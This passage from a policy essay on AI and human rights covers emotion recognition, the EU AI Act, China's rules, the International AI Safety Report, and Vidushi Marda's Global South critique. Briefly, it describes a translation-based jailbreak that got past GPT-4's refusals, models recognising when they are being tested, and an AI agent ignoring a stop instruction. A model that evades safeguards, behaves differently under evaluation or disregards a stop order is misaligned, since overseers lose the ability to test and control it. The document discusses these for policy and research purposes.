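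Accuracy has a more complicated effect on privacy than on any other right. A system that doesn't work easily fails the test of legality, necessity and proportionality, because a useless measure cannot be necessary. A system that did work would intrude more deeply, since it would disclose feelings that people had chosen to keep to themselves, but a government would also have a stronger case for using it. ARTICLE 19 treats surveillance as an inevitable outcome of every application, which is plausible for cameras in a railway station but much less so for a dashboard camera that stores nothing.

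Emotion recognition harms expression whether or not it is accurate. Students in Hangzhou changed their behaviour because the system could affect how their school saw them, even though many thought it was inaccurate. ARTICLE 19 adds that freedom of expression includes the right not to express oneself. It could have put more emphasis on the freedom to hold opinions, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects without exception. A machine that could accurately detect political feeling would directly threaten that freedom. Researchers at Sichuan Police College had proposed a similar system for use at borders, which would detect supporters of Tibetan independence from their facial movements.

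Discrimination by emotion recognition software comes partly from its errors. The report cites a test by Lauren Rhue on photographs of basketball players, in which software from the Chinese company Megvii rated Black faces twice as angry as white ones, and Microsoft's rated them three times as angry. Better training data might close that gap, but it would not help travellers who are nervous at borders because officers often stop people like them. An accurate system would still flag them as nervous.

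Article 14(3)(g) of the Covenant gives anyone facing a criminal charge the right "not to be compelled to testify against himself or to confess guilt". ARTICLE 19 argues that software which claims to detect guilt defeats this right, because suspects can refuse to speak but cannot withhold physical signals such as their pulse. It has strong evidence that this effect is intended. A 2014 paper from a Chinese police university proposed analysing fleeting expressions as a solution to the problem that suspects now stayed silent when questioned. EmoKit, which sells interrogation software, told police that they needed new technology because the law had raised standards of evidence.

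The legal argument is less settled than the report implies. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right against self-incrimination does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as blood or breath samples. A government could put heart rate in the same category. The better reply is that a blood sample shows what is in the blood, while an interrogation system uses the body to answer a question the suspect has declined to answer. The US Supreme Court suggested a similar distinction in *Schmerber v California* (1966), when it allowed a compulsory blood test but warned that lie detectors might be different. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it, so a Chinese suspect could not rely on either argument in practice.

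The claim that emotion recognition doesn't work justifies stopping its use in consequential decisions now, but not banning it permanently or forbidding research that might show what does work. The claim that it would be wrong even if accurate is more durable, but it rests mostly on compulsion, since students, employees, suspects and travellers at a border can't realistically refuse. Together the arguments make a strong case for a ban in those settings. Neither supports the full recommendation on ARTICLE 19's campaign page, which asks the international community to prohibit even the "conception" of these systems.

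Ahmed did not want to rest the case on existing law alone. She told Costigan that it could take a lifetime to get every harm into a UN charter, and that people should discuss the harms anyway.

### The medical and safety defence

Developers quoted in the Global Times also defended the technology in terms of rights. Ma Qingguo, a specialist in neuromanagement, said that the right to life is fundamental and that the technology can identify dangerous people before they act. Shi cited a bus driver in Guizhou who deliberately drove into a reservoir in July 2020, killing 21 people, and said that monitoring drivers could prevent such tragedies. EmoKit's head, Wei Qingchen, reported 78.8% accuracy in identifying schizophrenia in a project with a Beijing hospital, and nearly 70% for depression from voice alone.

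Drowsiness detection is the best example for defenders of emotion recognition. Researchers can check a detector against closed eyes or a drifting car, and the driver benefits from a warning. But detecting sleepiness requires no theory of emotion, and it would not have identified the Guizhou driver, who acted on purpose. Doctors can also check clinical tools against a diagnosis and the patient's own account. Wei's percentages still mean little without the number of healthy people the software wrongly identified as ill.

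ARTICLE 19 did not rebut this defence in any detail. Its report expressly leaves out an in-depth analysis of medical uses, but its recommendations make no exception for them.

### From the campaign to the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, would have allowed most emotion recognition as long as people were told about it. That June, the EU's data protection authorities recommended a ban with exceptions for uses such as health and research. ARTICLE 19, European Digital Rights, Access Now and other groups campaigned for a full ban. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban the technology in policing, border management, workplaces and schools. The compromise with national governments that December kept the ban only for workplaces and schools.

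Little is documented about Marda's part in this. Her profile at Data & Society, an American research institute that she advises, mentions EU-level advocacy on the Act but gives no further detail. A large coalition was responsible for the campaign's partial success.

Article 5(1)(f), which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A recital cites limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three scientific shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues had identified. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in schools. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to police interviews.

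The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 are not binding, but they settle many practical questions:

| Use | How the guidelines treat it |
|---|---|
| Noting that an employee is smiling | Outside the ban |
| Concluding from the smile that the employee is happy | Banned |
| Tracking the emotions of call-centre staff by voice | Banned |
| Tracking the emotions of the customers who call them | Outside the ban |
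| Measuring students' attention or interest from their faces | Banned |
| Monitoring employees' general stress levels | Banned, because the medical exception is narrow |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Inferring mood from written text alone | Outside the ban, because the text is not biometric data |

The safety exception covers life and health, so an employer cannot use it to catch thieves. Hangzhou's original system would be illegal in an EU school. The exclusion of text looks odd given the 2026 user study, in which words revealed more than faces did. An employer may learn more about how its staff feel from their messages, and this ban would not prevent that. Data protection law still applies, but Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* notes that emotion data does not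 always qualify for the stricter protection given to special categories such as health.

Police and border agencies may still use emotion recognition where other law permits it. The Act classes these systems as high-risk, along with polygraphs and similar tools, so they are subject to duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. It separately requires that people be told when a system is reading their emotions, with an exception for lawful crime detection. iBorderCtrl, a system tested in three EU countries, Hungary, Latvia and Greece, scanned travellers' faces for signs of deception while they answered questions.

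Those high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban for workplaces and schools stayed in place. The duties for emotion recognition now begin on 2 December 2027. Until then, a police force that buys an emotion recognition system must comply with data protection and fundamental rights law, but not with the safeguards that lawmakers chose instead of a ban.

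Breaches of the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. So far, no well-documented fine for emotion recognition has been issued under the Act. The clearest European penalty came earlier, under data protection law, when Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000 at the time) in 2022 over software that analysed customers' emotions in recorded calls. Under the Commission's reading, the new ban would not protect those customers.

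### China's rules

China has not adopted the ban that ARTICLE 19 recommended. Its Personal Information Protection Law, still a draft when the report appeared, took effect in November 2021. The law treats biometric data as sensitive and generally requires separate consent to process it, but it allows cameras in public places for public security, and police bought many of the systems in the report for that purpose. Rules on facial recognition that took effect in June 2025 define the technology as a means of identifying individuals, so they appear not to cover a camera that labels a student's mood without identifying the student.

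In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. The draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when a user is in serious distress.

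## Present harms, the Global South and AI safety, 2019–2026

In 2019, shortly before presenting the Delhi study, Marda wrote the introduction to *Global Information Society Watch 2019*, a collection of essays and country reports on AI. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of digital rights groups, published the collection with ARTICLE 19 and Sweden's development agency. In the introduction, Marda criticises how a small number of countries and companies dominate both the design of AI and the debate about its risks.

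### The 2019 essay

Critics often blame a flawed AI system on discriminatory data, its developers' biases or algorithms that nobody can inspect. Marda adds an explanation that runs through all three: a few people build AI systems and impose them on others. Large companies, mostly in the United States and increasingly in China, design the systems around assumptions that suit one setting. The systems are then taken from the Global North to the Global South, as pilot projects or in the name of economic development. Rich countries write safeguards for themselves, while much of the experimenting happens in places that have no part in the discussion.

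Marda says that popular accounts of AI lack nuance at both extremes. Some present it as a "silver bullet" for complex social problems, and she cites an article suggesting that AI could help end poverty. Others describe sex robots and superintelligent machines that treat people like "housecats", an image she takes from press coverage of Elon Musk. She says nothing more about superintelligence and does not argue that it is impossible or that nobody should study it. The essay is therefore weak evidence that she opposes research on existential risk, the possibility of AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

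A chapter by Paz Peña and Joana Varon in the same volume gives an example of the silver bullet. The Argentine province of Salta held data on 12,000 girls and young women aged 10 to 19, including their ethnicity, their disabilities and whether they had hot water at home. Microsoft provided a machine-learning system to predict which of them would become pregnant or leave school. The governor said the system could identify, five or six years ahead, a girl "86% predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that statistical errors had inflated the results and that the data could not support reliable predictions. Other provinces and a municipality in Colombia adopted the system anyway.

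The case only partly fits Marda's argument. An American company supplied the technology, and poor families bore the risk. But imposition from the North doesn't explain why Salta's own government wanted the system and prepared it with a local anti-abortion organisation, or why it then spread from one Latin American country to another.

Marda's conclusion allows for such cases because she warns against treating the Global South as a single place. She quotes the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, who uses the South as a metaphor for suffering caused by capitalism and colonialism, including that of undocumented immigrants and persecuted minorities in Europe and North America. She also calls human rights a minimum requirement for AI and notes the criticism that securing enough for everyone is essential but insufficient.

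### Choosing which risks to study

Her main practical complaint is that others base AI governance on evidence that leaves out countries in the Global South. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee ranks harms by how many published studies each has. Biased hiring software has 40, nearly all from the United States, while a welfare system that wrongly cuts off farmers in one Indian state has one. The committee would put hiring first even if the welfare system hurt more people, and new research money would go to hiring software, which already had the most studies. People can therefore mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of harm. Marda wants researchers to gather local evidence first and build governance models from it, rather than add Southern concerns afterwards, as is usual.

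The same reasoning also supports work on severe future risks, although Marda doesn't draw that conclusion. A catastrophe that has never happened has no case studies, but their absence is weak evidence about its probability. Researchers can use fieldwork to learn what a welfare system does to farmers, but to study such a catastrophe they have to rely on experiments, forecasts and warning signs.

Later signed essays, interviews or talks by Marda on AI safety, the international summits or existential risk are hard to find. The 2019 essay predates ChatGPT and describes AI as a tool mainly for prediction, classification and finding patterns, so it is an uncertain guide to her views on current models.

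### The AI Collaborative and Current AI

Marda now works for the AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropic network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam. According to The Omidyar Group's *Initiatives & Grants*, it aims to help regulate AI on democratic principles and give the public a voice in that regulation. Martin Tisné became its chief executive in November 2023, according to a biography from the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank. He had been a vice president at Luminate, another Omidyar organisation.

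Tisné also founded and chairs Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest that began at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) announced $400 million from the French government, the AI Collaborative and other governments, foundations and companies, but did not give each contributor's share. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* gives a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The money is for open-source tools, datasets in fields such as health and education, and ways to hold AI systems to account, including audits. Google and Salesforce, which both sell AI, are among the core partners and so are helping to pay for work on how to audit it.

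One early project addresses a problem Marda raised in 2019, that designers rarely build systems for the places where people will use them. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* reports that at the 2026 summit in New Delhi, Current AI showed a prototype device that answers spoken questions without an internet connection. It handles more than 22 languages, and Current AI developed it with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme.

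Marda's part in this work is unclear. Lists of advisers to the International AI Safety Report gave her affiliation as REAL ML in May 2024 and the AI Collaborative in January 2025, so she probably moved between those dates. Neither list includes a job title. Current AI's launch announcement doesn't mention her, and public sources don't establish which of the AI Collaborative's projects are hers.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

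Governments at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, commissioned the International AI Safety Report to summarise research on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. The British government's AI institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The experts who write the report control its content and do not recommend specific policies.

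According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to the senior advisers, and to companies and civil society groups. The writers and the chair considered the comments and made changes where they thought appropriate. Senior advisers are therefore reviewers, and the published procedure does not give them a vote or a veto.

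Marda was a senior adviser on three versions of Bengio's report: the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the 2026 edition. All three carry a disclaimer that separates the text from the views of individual advisers. The advisers in 2026 also included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such predictions. Being listed as an adviser shows that someone agreed to review the work, but not which comments they made or which findings they accept.

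In 2019, Marda objected that others add Southern concerns to a discussion already under way. The safety report partly repeats this pattern. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and other Southern countries nominate panel members, who comment on drafts. But almost all of the 2026 writers who list an employer work for institutions in Europe or North America, though they may come from other regions or have done research there. The clearest exception works at Concordia AI in Beijing. The panel may also have influenced the report before the drafts were written, since Bengio thanked its members in 2024 for helping to shape the scope.

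### What the 2026 edition left out

The contents pages of the three editions allow a rough test of the criticism that AI safety work neglects present harms:

| Subject | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Own section | Own section, 8 pages | Outside the scope |
| Privacy | Own section | Own section, 5 pages | Outside the scope |
| Concentration of AI development | Own section on market concentration | Own section, 5 pages | No section of its own |
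| Unequal access | Own section on the global AI divide | Own section on the divide in research and development, 4 pages | No section of its own, but a note on uneven adoption |
| Loss of control over AI | Own section | Own section, 10 pages | Own section, 8 pages |

The criticism doesn't hold for the 2025 edition, which gave bias nearly as much space as loss of control. It is stronger for the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and no longer cover bias, privacy, copyright or environmental effects. Bengio's reasons are that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report can complement other work, including that of a new UN scientific panel on AI. This division of labour is reasonable if the UN panel covers the missing subjects in similar depth and governments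 read both.

However, the "emerging" risks in the 2026 edition include some that already hurt people, such as scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. The edition also has a new section on risks to human autonomy, and reports that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, compared with probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The subjects it dropped include discrimination and privacy, which are the core of the human rights case against AI.

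All three editions cover only general-purpose AI, an older restriction that matters more for Marda's own research. Delhi's hotspot maps and the classroom cameras in Hangzhou were each built for a single task, so they would have been outside the scope even when bias had its own section. Bengio did not present the 2025 edition as a complete account of AI's effects on society, but a government that used it as one could overlook systems its own police already run.

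### The case for early work on severe risks

Safety researchers reply that some harms would be too severe to study only after they happen. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

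For example, in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Waiting for a first attack would have provided better evidence but allowed unacceptable harm. Testing has also become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous capability before release. Better tests take time to develop, which is another reason to start early.

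An epidemic started with the help of AI would also reach the Global South, where countries with few hospital beds and late access to vaccines would probably suffer most. In a report by Encode Justice (2025), a youth organisation that campaigns on AI policy, youth advocates from the Global South wrote that AI's risks and opportunities are shared across borders, and concluded that people like them must help write the rules. Their argument counters the suggestion that severe risks are only a Northern concern, but it also supports Marda's complaint about who gets to decide.

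Critics worry that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The result is reassuring about public opinion, but it doesn't show how governments and foundations divide their money or staff, where putting more into one problem can leave less for another.

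The same tools can also serve both agendas. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got past the refusals of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, while the English versions almost never did. Developers may have fixed this weakness since, but only tests in many languages can show whether they have. Such tests could also show whether a health chatbot understands a patient who speaks Zulu. Similarly, one incident database could record both a discriminatory welfare decision and an AI agent that ignored an instruction to stop.

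People who use the same tools can still reach different conclusions. A safety evaluation usually tests what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The human rights-based approach also requires showing that the police have a lawful reason to use the system at all, which no benchmark can establish.

### The argument in New Delhi

The summits have changed since Bletchley Park. In *France's AI Action Summit*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the Paris meeting as a move from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning adoption. India's AI Impact Summit followed in February 2026. According to Brookings' *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), it was the first major meeting in the series held in the Global South, and it focused on who benefits from AI and under what conditions.

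Abhishek Singh, a senior figure in the Indian government's AI programme, defended the change on the Oxford Policy Pod. He argued for rules that favour responsible use over restrictions on development, and warned of the risks of depending only on Western models. At the summit, he accepted the need for safety, saying that Bengio's report had identified the risks of frontier models but that countries also needed the technical means to measure them. Most benchmarks are in English, while India has 22 official languages.

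Singh was speaking at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, introduced the network with an argument close to Marda's. She said that many Southern countries are unlikely to have their own AI safety institute soon, and that civil society groups working near where AI is used can find risks that laboratory tests miss. The network plans to build multilingual benchmarks, classify gender-related harms for an incident database and evaluate AI tools for clinicians.

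Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of such a risk. An English speaker would say that a pregnant woman's "waters have broken", but the local phrase translates literally as "thrown away water". A system that doesn't recognise the phrase could miss a medical emergency. A benchmark made by translating English questions might never include it, because writing that test requires someone who knows what patients say.

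Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the network "timely but also late", according to Digital Watch's account of the session. He said Kenya was the only country from the Global South in the international group of AI safety institutes. He also wanted safety to include bias and environmental damage, two of the subjects the 2026 report had just dropped.

Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist who co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, had been India's nominee on the panel for the 2024 and 2025 reports. The Carnegie Endowment presented a later interview with him as correcting the view that India had set aside frontier risks. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, took a similar position in a foreword to the 2026 report, supporting tests for dangerous capabilities and writing that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion.

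Others distrusted talk of AI's benefits. Computer Says Maybe announced a follow-up to its podcast series *The Vaporstate*, in partnership with the AI Now Institute and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group. For the follow-up, the producers interviewed twelve experts about terms they say government and industry have co-opted, such as "sovereignty" and "AI for good". Marda's 2019 essay gives some support to this suspicion, describing governments anxious not to "miss the AI bus" and a widespread assumption that using AI for development is inherently good. Her warning against treating the South as one place also applies to the summit, because the Indian government can speak for poorer countries internationally while its police misuse data about poor people in India.

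At the summit, major AI companies also made voluntary commitments to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual benchmarks. Amir Banifatemi, who oversees AI ethics and safety at the technology company Cognizant, pointed out at the network's launch that companies face no penalty for being unsafe. Aneja answered that procurement could provide one. A health ministry buying a chatbot can write the required test results into the contract and refuse to pay if the product fails in its patients' languages.
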